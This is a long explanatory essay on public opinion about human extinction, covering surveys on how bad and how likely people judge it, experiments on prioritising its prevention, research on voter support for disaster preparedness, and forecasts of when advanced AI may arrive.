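Some of the evidence fits the idea that people care about making existing lives better but not much about creating new ones. When Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. People who thought that an extra happy person improves the world were more likely to say that extinction is bad, though the correlation was only 0.22. The Unjournal also took the main result as a sign that people don't first react like utilitarians who want to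 maximise total happiness.

But the utopia results are hard to explain on a purely person-centred view. If only existing people count, a wonderful future makes an 80% catastrophe worse, because some of the 6.4 billion people who die might have lived to enjoy it. Far fewer of the survivors would live to see it, since humanity would have to recover first. So a wonderful future should have made people less likely to call extinction uniquely bad, but the share saying so more than tripled in both countries. The 23% of British and 33% of American respondents who still did not call it uniquely bad are the most likely to hold a firmly person-centred view, though some may discount the future heavily or have doubted that the utopia would arrive.

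Someone who gives existing people priority but future people a little weight may still disagree with the majority and judge extinction uniquely bad. Suppose she thinks preventing a birth is 1% as bad as causing a death, whenever the birth would have happened. The 130 million births a year then count as 1.3 million deaths, and extinction is uniquely bad if humanity would otherwise have lasted more than about 3,700 years. To avoid that conclusion, she would have to give possible people almost no weight, also discount by date, or expect humanity to die out fairly soon.

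The person-centred view also faces the non-identity problem. If an action is wrong only when it is worse for someone, there is no objection to a reckless policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later, among people who would not otherwise have been born. Parfit was sure there must be an objection but admitted that he had not found the principle behind it. So neither side has a complete theory, and respondents who give weight only to existing people can't fairly be accused of a simple error.

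Other answers suggest that people do value humanity's survival for its own sake. Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People also tended to think extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering. The list may have reminded people of some reasons, so their answers don't show which ones they would have thought of unprompted. Coleman and colleagues say they did not rigorously examine people's moral preferences towards those already alive, so their surveys can't show how many people hold the person-centred view.

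In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare futures for humanity without bringing in any deaths. In one example, people chose between a population of 1 billion at a time for 300 years and a population of 1 million at a time for 300,000 years. They preferred the smaller population that lasts longer, although the total number of people and the amount of happiness are the same in both. Anyone who discounts future lives at a constant rate should prefer the larger population, because its people live sooner. At a rate of 1% a year, they would value it about 950 times as much as the smaller one.

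So the public may care a great deal about humanity continuing and still think the deaths of 6.4 billion people are worse than the end of the species. People choose continuation when a question mentions no deaths, but most give more weight to the deaths when they have to compare continuation with billions of deaths. Reminding people about the long term changes some minds, but a clear majority judges extinction worse only when told that the future would be wonderful.

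*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* counts future lives equally with present ones, arguing that there is no good reason to prefer an unknown person alive today to an unknown person in the future. It adds that policy on catastrophic risks should follow the majority view, which may be different from its own. For Parfit, a democratic government may have to respect what most citizens think, but their agreement can't show that they are right, just as popular support couldn't justify an aggressive war. The surveys can only help establish what a government has to respect, and the majority view on extinction depends on how good people are told the future will be.

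## How high people rank preventing extinction among public priorities

People can think human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still want the government to spend its money on hospitals. They may consider extinction too unlikely to worry about, or doubt that anyone could prevent it. Judgments about how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much priority preventing it deserves are therefore distinct.

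The expected number of lives saved by reducing extinction risk depends on how large the risk is. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of extinction this century by one hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 4 million lives on average (0.0005 × 8 billion), without counting anyone born later. If the risk is only one in 15 million, the same proportional cut would save about five lives.

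Coleman and colleagues ran three surveys and two experiments between July 2022 and March 2024, with 2,147 people in total. They found that about two-thirds of Americans and Chinese people think extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad), Americans rated it 5.56 on average, although Schubert and colleagues had found that most people do not judge it uniquely bad. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is and how much priority preventing it should have.

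### How likely people think extinction is

The median answer among 185 Americans was a 5% chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. Among 143 people in China, who were asked about "this century", it was 15%. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China because they thought people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and be more optimistic about the future. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The Chinese sample was also of lower quality, since 59 of the original 202 people failed an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 Americans.

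Another 251 Americans also gave a median of 5% in 2024, as did 395 Americans in a 2018 online survey, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. The 2018 survey's medians for 50 and 500 years were 1% and 20%. A panel of 80 experts on extinction risk gave a similar median of 6%.

The public's estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is asked, so they don't show that the public agrees with the experts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said his team asked several hundred people for the chance of extinction by 2100, and the median was again 5%. When the team gave the same people a list of real but improbable events with their probabilities and asked again, the median was one in 15 million.

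The lower figure is no more reliable. When the team removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Estimates of particular risks are also unstable. Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI alone, three times what Coleman's American respondents gave for all causes. In the 2018 survey, 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never think about extinction, so probably many respondents had no estimate in mind until asked.

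### Agreeing, spending and ranking

In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Their median answers were that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk and that it currently spends 2%. The world spends about 11% of its income on health care, so it is hard to read the answer as a considered budget, but it does show that people want more spending than they think there is.

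Neither question required respondents to give anything up. In the 2024 survey, they ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8 (least important).

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction in the next 100 years | 5.32 |
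| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Preventing extinction came sixth of the eight priorities, though possibly few people ranked it there. The standard deviation of its rankings was 2.73, the largest of the eight. Random rankings would have given about 2.3, so answers must have clustered towards the two ends of the list. Some people ranked extinction first or second, and more ranked it last or second-last.

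The rank of extinction prevention also depends on what else is on the list. The researchers chose mostly domestic services, and a list that included space exploration and the arts would have moved extinction prevention up even if no one's views had changed. People can rank it low and still want more spent on it. A voter can think healthcare matters most but want the next billion dollars to go to pandemic defences, if healthcare already gets plenty.

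The gap between 63% agreement and sixth place has at least two causes. The agreement question didn't ask people to weigh preventing extinction against other issues, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. The 2018 survey used a slider from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that preventing extinction should be the government's number one priority. Only 36 of the 395 respondents chose 10, although this question didn't mention other issues either. The median was 6.2, compared with 2.5 for how much people thought the government was already doing. A reader objected that people would probably give similar answers about education, healthcare or anything else they were asked about on its own.

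### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before respondents would make preventing it the very highest priority. The median answer, which they call the *required likelihood*, was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The required likelihood was higher than the respondent's own estimate of the risk for 71% of American and 64% of Chinese respondents.

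These people seem to be saying that extinction is not likely enough to come first. But 63% of the same Americans had agreed that preventing it should come first. The two groups add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the sample must have agreed and then set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk. Perhaps they took "the very highest priority" to mean something like "very important" when they read it in a statement, and to mean first place only when they had to attach a number to it.

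A threshold of 30% is also very high if people are weighing expected deaths, since a 30% chance of 8 billion deaths equals 2.4 billion expected deaths. The researchers suspected that people had not grasped the scale of the loss, so in January 2023 they tried to make it more obvious.

### The city of one million

Researchers adapted *unit asking*, a technique from charity research in which donors say what they would give to help one person and then what they would give to help a group. They ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans and published their plan in advance. Half of the participants first read about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. Then all participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

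Answering the city question first lowered the median likelihood at which people would put preventing extinction first from 20% to 9.5%. That is a large change for one added question, but far smaller than consistent answers would require. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city. Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain, and who counts only expected deaths, should put extinction first at a probability of 1/8,000, or about 0.01%. People may have noticed that their second answer should be lower than their first without working out how much lower.

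Participants then compared extinction prevention with each of five other issues (healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness) on a scale from −3, strongly favouring the other issue, to +3, strongly favouring extinction prevention. The average rating across the five comparisons was 0.54 for the control group and 0.64 for those who had first considered the city, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

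Coleman and colleagues infer that people don't mainly set their priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be for them to prioritize it. Their experiment is a weak test of this because the prompt moved few people across their own threshold. The share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate fell from 75% before the prompt to 63% after it, a change of about 12 people in every 100. If each of them had responded by raising extinction one point on the scale, the average would have risen by 0.12. The observed rise was 0.10. With samples of this size, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so people might be ignoring their thresholds or following them moderately well.

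### A lesson in expected value

The second experiment, in March 2023, tested whether people would give extinction more priority if they knew how to reason about unlikely disasters. Some of the 568 Americans first took a 10- to 15-minute course on calculating expected value. One example explained that safety measures against a volcano were worth paying for even though it would probably not erupt, because an eruption could kill thousands of people. The course ended with three practice problems, and 85% of the trainees solved at least two. The researchers then told the trainees to apply the method to the remaining questions.

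The table compares the two experiments. The priority scores are averages on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Measure | No city question | City question | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
| Priority of extinction prevention | +0.54 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

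Training had no detectable effect on people's priorities or on how likely they thought extinction would have to be for preventing it to come first. It did lower their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, which was not the direction the researchers had hoped for. As a result, more trained than untrained people thought extinction was too unlikely for preventing it to come first.

The course may simply have made people more careful with probabilities. The untrained group's estimate of 12% was unusually high, since Americans in the other two surveys gave 5%. The question in this experiment named nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics, and these vivid examples may have raised untrained people's estimates. The two groups may also have differed in who remained by the end, because the researchers excluded 37 people who failed the checks or did not finish, and only the trained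 group had to complete a course.

Someone who multiplies probability by stakes should give a risk less priority when their estimate of its probability falls by more than half. The trained group's estimates fell that much, but it gave the risk the same priority as everyone else. This is better evidence against expected-value reasoning than anything in the city experiment. If the course had also made people take the stakes more seriously, cancelling out the lower probability, their required likelihood should have fallen, but it hardly moved. The link between likelihood and priority is also weak outside experiments. In the 2018 survey, the correlation between people's estimates of the risk and the priority they wanted the government to give it was about 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

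### Comparisons that point in opposite directions

In Coleman and colleagues' city experiment, people on average favoured extinction prevention over the other five issues, but participants in the training experiment two months later favoured the other issues. The control groups differ by 1.2 points (bottom row of the second table), about twelve times the effect of the city question. Coleman and colleagues do not discuss this difference, which is puzzling because both samples were Americans from the same website, with average ages of 39 and 40.

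The order of the questions may have mattered. In the city experiment, participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone on Earth if it happened, and they estimated its likelihood only after stating their priorities. In the training experiment, they estimated the likelihood first. Writing down an estimate such as 5% or 12% may have reminded people that extinction probably won't happen. The size of the estimate can't have mattered much, because the trained group gave much lower estimates and ended up with the same priorities. The city experiment also stated explicitly that extinction meant the killing of the entire human population.

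An experiment that randomly varied the order and the wording could settle this. The comparison between groups within each experiment is still sound, and it shows that neither intervention had a large effect. It is not yet known whether Americans on balance would put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare, education and the other issues. The 2024 ranking agrees with the training experiment, with the same five issues at an average rank of 4.2, ahead of extinction at 5.3. In its planned national surveys, ORI will ask how much people think society should do about extinction when doing more means doing less about other global problems, such as basic needs.

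### Whether priorities are fixed

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities "appear relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions". "Hard to change" is fair, at least for one prompt and one short course. "Fixed" is harder to reconcile with a difference of 1.2 points between two similar groups who answered slightly different questionnaires. People may have no settled ranking and build one from whatever the questionnaire has just made them think about. If so, a lesson in arithmetic would change their ranking little, while a description of everyone dying might change it a lot.

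The researchers also list beliefs that they did not measure well, any of which could keep priorities steady while estimates and thresholds move. The most obvious is that people put present suffering first. The four top-ranked issues are all present hardships. But extinction within a century would also kill billions of people, and most respondents said that they had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year over the century. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Respondents ranked extinction above car crashes, but they ranked homelessness above both, although it would be expected to kill far fewer people than either. So they can't have been ranking issues by expected deaths, and their order looks more like sympathy for people in visible need.

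If that is right, we should expect people to also give low priority to preventing disasters that would kill millions without causing extinction. Coleman and colleagues suggest comparing extinction with other catastrophic risks, which would show whether people are reluctant to prioritise preventing extinction in particular or any disaster that has not happened yet.

Another possible explanation is doubt about what can be done. In the first survey, 92% of Americans said that humanity could take actions to reduce the risk "at least slightly". In the training experiment, a smaller share, 67%, agreed that society could *meaningfully* reduce it this century. People rated governments' ability to make a difference if they wanted to at 5.78 out of 7, companies' at 4.87 and typical citizens' at 3.04. Even people who think the risk can be reduced may think that governments won't want to reduce it, or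 that nobody knows which measures would work.

Such doubts would also make a high required likelihood more reasonable. The question asks how probable extinction would have to be, but leaves out how much of the risk society could remove. If a respondent thinks the best available programme would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk, then it saves 40,000 lives on average when the risk is 5%, and 240,000 when it is 30%. She might sensibly want the risk to be 30% before putting the programme ahead of healthcare. This is the most promising untested explanation, as neither experiment tried to change people's beliefs about what would work.

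The last belief on the list is that extinction is inevitable and that lowering the risk this century would only postpone it. Some indirect evidence comes from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), in which Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and non-religious groups. About a third said the world would end in their lifetime. But "the end of the world" is broader than extinction. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that leads to utopia.

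People who expected the end soon saw risks such as climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe, and were more willing to support costly action against them. People who believed that the end was in God's hands and would fulfil a prophecy were less willing. These are correlations, but they suggest that fatalism depends less on how near people think the end is than on whether they think humans control it. Since nine in ten of Coleman's American respondents thought that human action could lower the risk, this kind of fatalism probably explains the priorities of a minority at most.

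## Why prevention that pays off later wins less public support

Nobody has tested whether people give extinction a low priority because they doubt that anyone can prevent it. Political scientists have tested whether similar doubts affect support for more ordinary policies that cost money now and bring benefits later, such as pension reforms. Elections also help check surveys, because they show what voters reward and not just what people say they approve of.

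Suppose a government wants to raise taxes to build a flood wall that a town will probably need in about 30 years. A voter could oppose the tax because she cares less about a flood in 30 years than about her income now. She could care about the flood but doubt that later governments will finish the wall. She could trust them but not want to pay to protect strangers who will live there in the future. Or she could fail to notice the benefit, and so give the government no credit, because the town doesn't flood if the wall works.

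The best way to raise support for prevention depends on why support is low. A law that stops ministers from spending the money on something else may win over voters who don't trust them to spend it on prevention, but it gives impatient voters no reason to change their minds.

### Relief and preparedness at the ballot box

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how Americans vote after their government spends money on disasters, using records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in about 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who have lost their crops, from spending on preparedness beforehand, such as flood control and emergency planning. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year, and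 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The statistical model compared each county with itself at other elections, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result. It also controlled for national swings, the damage each county had suffered, and how well the president's party had done there in the previous election.

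Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. They detected no gain from preparedness spending. Their best estimate of its effect was slightly below zero, and even the top of the 95% range was only about a sixth of the estimate for relief.

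However, counties where the president's party had done one percentage point better at the previous election received about 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, but some of the pattern could still arise because governments sent money where they expected to gain votes. Evidence from Germany supports the finding that voters reward relief. The governing Social Democrats gained about 7 percentage points in the regions that received help after the 2002 Elbe flood.

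### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Ignoring preparedness is hard to justify, because it appears to prevent much more damage than it costs. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle in the later part of their data, so a 1% increase, which cost about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each extra dollar spent.

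Flood defences last longer than one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defences lose 6% of their effect each year. Each cycle's benefit is then worth about 68% of the previous cycle's, and adding up all future cycles gives about $15 in benefits per dollar spent.

The $7.37 figure is rough, with a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 because of the uncertainty around the 0.105%. Healy and Malhotra note that it is an average, and the next project may do less good than the ones the government has already chosen. About 65% of counties received no preparedness money in a typical cycle, so some of the $47 billion of damage happened where there was no spending to raise by 1%, which probably makes the estimate too high. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

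Even at the bottom of the range, preparedness would be worth more than it cost. In the cycle before the 2000 election, the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending another dollar per person on preparedness, $291 million in total, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

### Cheques and shared benefits

Healy and Malhotra looked for signs of impatience among voters in two ways. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, as they might have if they ignored preparedness because its benefits came too late. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over three years, though it should have won more votes if voters had short memories. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, suggest that these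 comparisons may have found no impatience because the dates differed by only about two years. A voter could treat those dates alike and still care much less about a benefit in 40 years.

Voters rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending may therefore win less support because little of it reaches voters personally, rather than because it comes before a disaster. The election data can't separate these two explanations, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

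### Doubt that government will deliver

In a 2008 experiment, Jacobs and Matthews showed Americans a plan to reform Social Security, the federal pension programme. Without the reform, the programme would run short of money, leading to large tax rises and benefit cuts. The reform would avoid these through slightly higher taxes and slightly lower benefits now. The researchers randomly assigned people to be told that the shortage would come in 5, 10 or 40 years, and kept everything else the same.

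*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) reported the first wave of the survey, with 1,067 people. Most opposed the reform. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 higher when the shortage was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. The real effect of a 40-year delay may be larger, because people did not fully accept the date. When asked when the trouble would start, those told 40 years gave a median answer of 20 years.

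People noticed the delay but did not seem to want a larger benefit to make up for it. In some versions, the benefit stayed the same size regardless of the delay, so the yearly return fell from about 15% at 5 years to 2% at 40. In others, the benefit grew with the delay to keep the return at 2.9%. Delay reduced support by about as much in both. If people had applied a constant discount rate, delay should have reduced support much less when the benefit grew, so the usual formula describes these answers badly.

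The effect of delay depended on trust in government. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, moving the benefit from 5 to 40 years away reduced willingness to pay by about 18 points out of 100. Among people who thought it wasted less, the delay had no detectable effect, although impatience alone should have affected both groups.

This evidence is weaker than the contrast makes it look. Jacobs and Matthews found the pattern when they measured trust with the question about waste, but not with the standard three-question scale of trust in government. Even with the waste question, the pattern was statistically significant only for whether people would pay the costs, not for the broader measure of support. The 18-point figure comes from people who had read no assurance that the plan would work. Trying several combinations makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.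 People also trusted or distrusted the government before the study began, so those who distrusted it may have differed in other ways that made them dislike delay.

To reduce doubts about the plan, the researchers told some respondents, chosen at random, that experts agreed it would work and that it was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". In the first wave, this raised confidence in the plan by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not detectably change the effect of delay. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) look back on the research and write that the reassurance significantly reduced the effect of delay. The difference may come from a second wave of interviews in the summer of 2008, which the published article includes. A 0.04 rise in confidence seems too small to have had much effect, so the reassurance may have worked mainly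 by keeping people from thinking about what could go wrong.

In their published article, Jacobs and Matthews conclude that the bias towards the present comes "in large part" from uncertainty, and they find little evidence of impatience. They distinguish doubt about whether a policy will work as intended from doubt about whether politicians will stick to it. They also found no sign that trusting people ignored the date because they had read less carefully.

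In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. These results suggest that people care whether the money will be spent as promised, but they don't show that a trust fund makes people indifferent to a 40-year wait.

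If the conclusion holds beyond pensions, distrust may also explain some of the survey answers about saving lives. Americans surveyed in 1991 wanted 11 lives saved 50 years from then for each life saved immediately, perhaps partly because they distrusted whoever would run the later programme. But many people in the pension study could expect the reform to benefit them or their children. Trust may do less to raise support for a policy that benefits only people nobody alive today will meet.

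### Paying for people who come later

Researchers have tested whether people will pay to help strangers by using games in which someone else gets the benefit. In Hauser, Rand and colleagues' *Cooperating with the future* (2014), five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If it took more, every later group got nothing. To refill the pool, the players together had to give up at least half of what they could have earned, for people who could not reward or punish them.

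The groups almost always destroyed the resource when each player decided alone, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. Groups consistently preserved it when they voted, with each player proposing an amount and everybody receiving the median proposal.

A vote can help even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose each player has a 70% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to take only 10 units, and otherwise takes 20. If players decide alone, all five must hold back for the pool to survive, because a single player taking 20 brings the total to 60, which is too much. The chance that all five hold back is about 17%. With a vote, only three players need to hold back, so the pool's chance of surviving rises to about 84%.

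According to Hauser and colleagues, voting worked because it let the majority restrain the few who took too much and because it reassured people who would cooperate only if others did. It worked only when the result bound everyone. A Practical Ethics blog post about the study leaves open whether voting also made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

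Jacquet and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, varied when the reward arrived and who received it. Players could pay into a group fund or keep their money and run a high risk of losing an extra sum. Players who succeeded would receive the extra sum the next day in some groups and several weeks later in others. In a third set of groups, the money would instead pay for planting trees, which would benefit many other people over the following decades. Waiting several weeks had a fairly weak effect, but every group playing for trees missed its target.

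The tree condition delayed the benefit, but it also replaced the players' personal reward of money with a benefit spread over many people. The failure could therefore reflect impatience, unwillingness to pay for strangers, or doubt that the trees would do much good. The loss of the personal reward is the most likely explanation, because a delay of a few weeks had only a weak effect. However, that result is little evidence of how people treat delays of decades.

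In both games, people who had to decide separately usually failed to provide for the future. Hauser and colleagues also showed that this can happen even when a majority is willing to pay. A tax is more like the vote in their game than like a voluntary contribution, because it binds everyone. But their players knew exactly how much they could take without destroying the pool, and real voters rarely know such limits. Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, add that games in which other participants represent future generations may encourage people to behave as they think they should.

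Large majorities do say they would make sacrifices for future generations. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries between 2009 and 2011. In every country except Latvia (48%), most people agreed that reforms were needed for the sake of later generations, even if people today had to make some sacrifices. Agreement exceeded 70% in most countries and was almost unrelated to political views. But the survey didn't specify the reforms or the sacrifices, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

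Agneman and colleagues asked 1,615 Swedish adults about four climate policies that would make flights, food, fuel and clothing more expensive. They varied the price rises at random and used each respondent's own spending to calculate what each policy would cost them. Respondents also divided an imaginary sum between people living today and in 2100, 2300 and 2500, giving the most to people living today and less to each later group. The beta-delta model, which allows for present bias, fitted these answers slightly better than a constant discount rate did.

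People who gave more to distant generations were more likely to support the climate policies, even after the researchers allowed for age, income, education, gender and where they lived. This correlation can't show that concern for the future caused the support, so the researchers also varied the order of the questions. Half the respondents divided the money before judging the policies, and half afterwards. Those who divided it first had also read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years.

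Dividing the money first raised support for the policies by about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale, or 15% of a standard deviation. That is about half the effect that the broken-bottle thought experiment had on general concern for future people. The effect appeared whether the policies were cheap or expensive for the respondent. It was clear among women and non-binary respondents but not among men, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

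The experiment shows that thinking about later generations can make people slightly more willing to accept a cost, but not why. The estimate of descendants may have led participants to see strangers as family, or dividing the money may have reminded them that future generations exist. The experiment had too few participants to test the two parts separately.

### Paying to stay in the game

The preprint *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* tests prevention in a game that removes most of the usual reasons for resisting it. Participants earned a bonus over 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which would wipe out their bonus and end the game. Before each round, they could spend some of their earnings to reduce the risk, and every £0.02 halved it. The protection worked immediately and always as promised, and it benefited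 only the person who paid.

At a steady risk of 5%, a player who never paid would have about a 0.6% chance of surviving all 100 rounds. How much a player should pay depends on the stake, which is roughly the bonus so far plus what the player can still expect to earn. Against a 10% risk, the first £0.02 removes five percentage points, so it is worth paying if the stake is above £0.40. The second £0.02 removes another 2.5 points and is worth paying above £0.80. Against a 2.5% risk, the first payment is worth making only if the stake is above £1.60. A player with more than £0.80 at stake should therefore make two more payments against the largest risk than against the smallest.

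Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, which is what would happen if someone spent about the same against every risk. Similarly, people in the extinction surveys barely adjusted their priorities to the probability. Participants also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

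So people can spend too little on prevention even when they trust it completely and benefit from it themselves. A dislike of paying for disasters that might not happen can't explain this alone, because the players didn't spend too little on the small risks. The sums were pennies and the players saw the risk every round, whereas voters face most disasters rarely and have to judge the odds themselves.

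### Disasters that never happen

Preparedness is hard to reward partly because voters can't see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra estimate that doubling preparedness spending would reduce damage by about 7%. Total damage in the three years before an election ranged from $10.8 billion in 1988 to $61.8 billion in 1996. Even a voter who wanted to reward preparedness couldn't notice a 7% reduction amid changes that large. Relief is much easier to judge, because people know what they have received.

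Healy and Malhotra tested part of this idea and found that voters did not reward the largest preparedness projects, which should be the easiest to notice. But people can notice a large levee without noticing the floods it prevents, and the researchers had no data on news coverage.

Voters do seem to support protection when a disaster has just shown them what its absence costs. Experts had warned about levees in California's Central Valley before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The following year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County, which would receive little direct benefit from most of the spending, 67% voted for it. These voters were willing to pay for strangers, at least while Katrina was fresh in their minds. (Britons who favoured flood policies for their own generation had also just been through a very wet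 winter.)

Such support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The real fall was probably smaller, because the questions differed and fewer people will name an issue as their top concern than as one of their top two.

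Governments may be able to make preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' share of the vote moved 1.9 points further in their favour in these communities than elsewhere. But officials chose the communities, and Healy and Malhotra say other differences between them and the rest could explain the gap.

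Doubt about delivery has the most direct experimental support of the four causes. That support comes from the follow-up studies on trust funds and local control and, less securely, from the experiment that reassured people about Social Security. The games show that some people won't pay for strangers, but also that a binding vote can overcome this when they are a minority. Studies that tested impatience found little support for it, though no policy study tested it over more than 40 years. The evidence for invisibility comes from election results and the aftermath of particular disasters. To test it, researchers could randomly tell some voters how much damage a levee had prevented, and see whether they became more willing to pay for the next one. Nobody seems to have repeated the Social Security experiment with flood or pandemic defences either, so it is uncertain how much trust would help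 when the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen.

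## What this implies for support for reducing the risk of AI catastrophe

An *AI catastrophe* is a disaster in which advanced AI kills a very large number of people or ends humanity. The findings on discounting suggest a simple argument for expecting the public to care little about preventing one:

- An AI catastrophe, if one happens, is decades away.
- People give less weight to deaths that are decades away.
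- They reduce the weight so much that even a catastrophe matters little to them.
- People support a policy in proportion to the weight they give to the deaths it would prevent.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. People often discount distant deaths, though how much varies greatly with the question they are asked. The other three claims are less well supported.

### How far away a catastrophe might be

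Nobody can reliably date a catastrophe that may never happen, so forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with strong records of predicting events) in April and May 2026. One question was about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

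The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. It tries to predict when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares real progress with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. One of the forecasters is more cautious and gives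 a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a pause would push the dates back.

Neither group is forecasting a catastrophe. A dangerous system could come before AGI or years after it, and AGI may never cause a disaster. Small differences in definition can also shift the forecast dates by decades. According to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116.

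The later forecasts may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a research group that runs these tests, reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

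The public's expectations about when powerful AI will arrive are mixed. The same survey asked when AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. But 55% of Americans in a poll by Public First thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that Americans expected AGI within five years. People may interpret these questions very differently, but many seem to expect powerful AI within their lifetimes.

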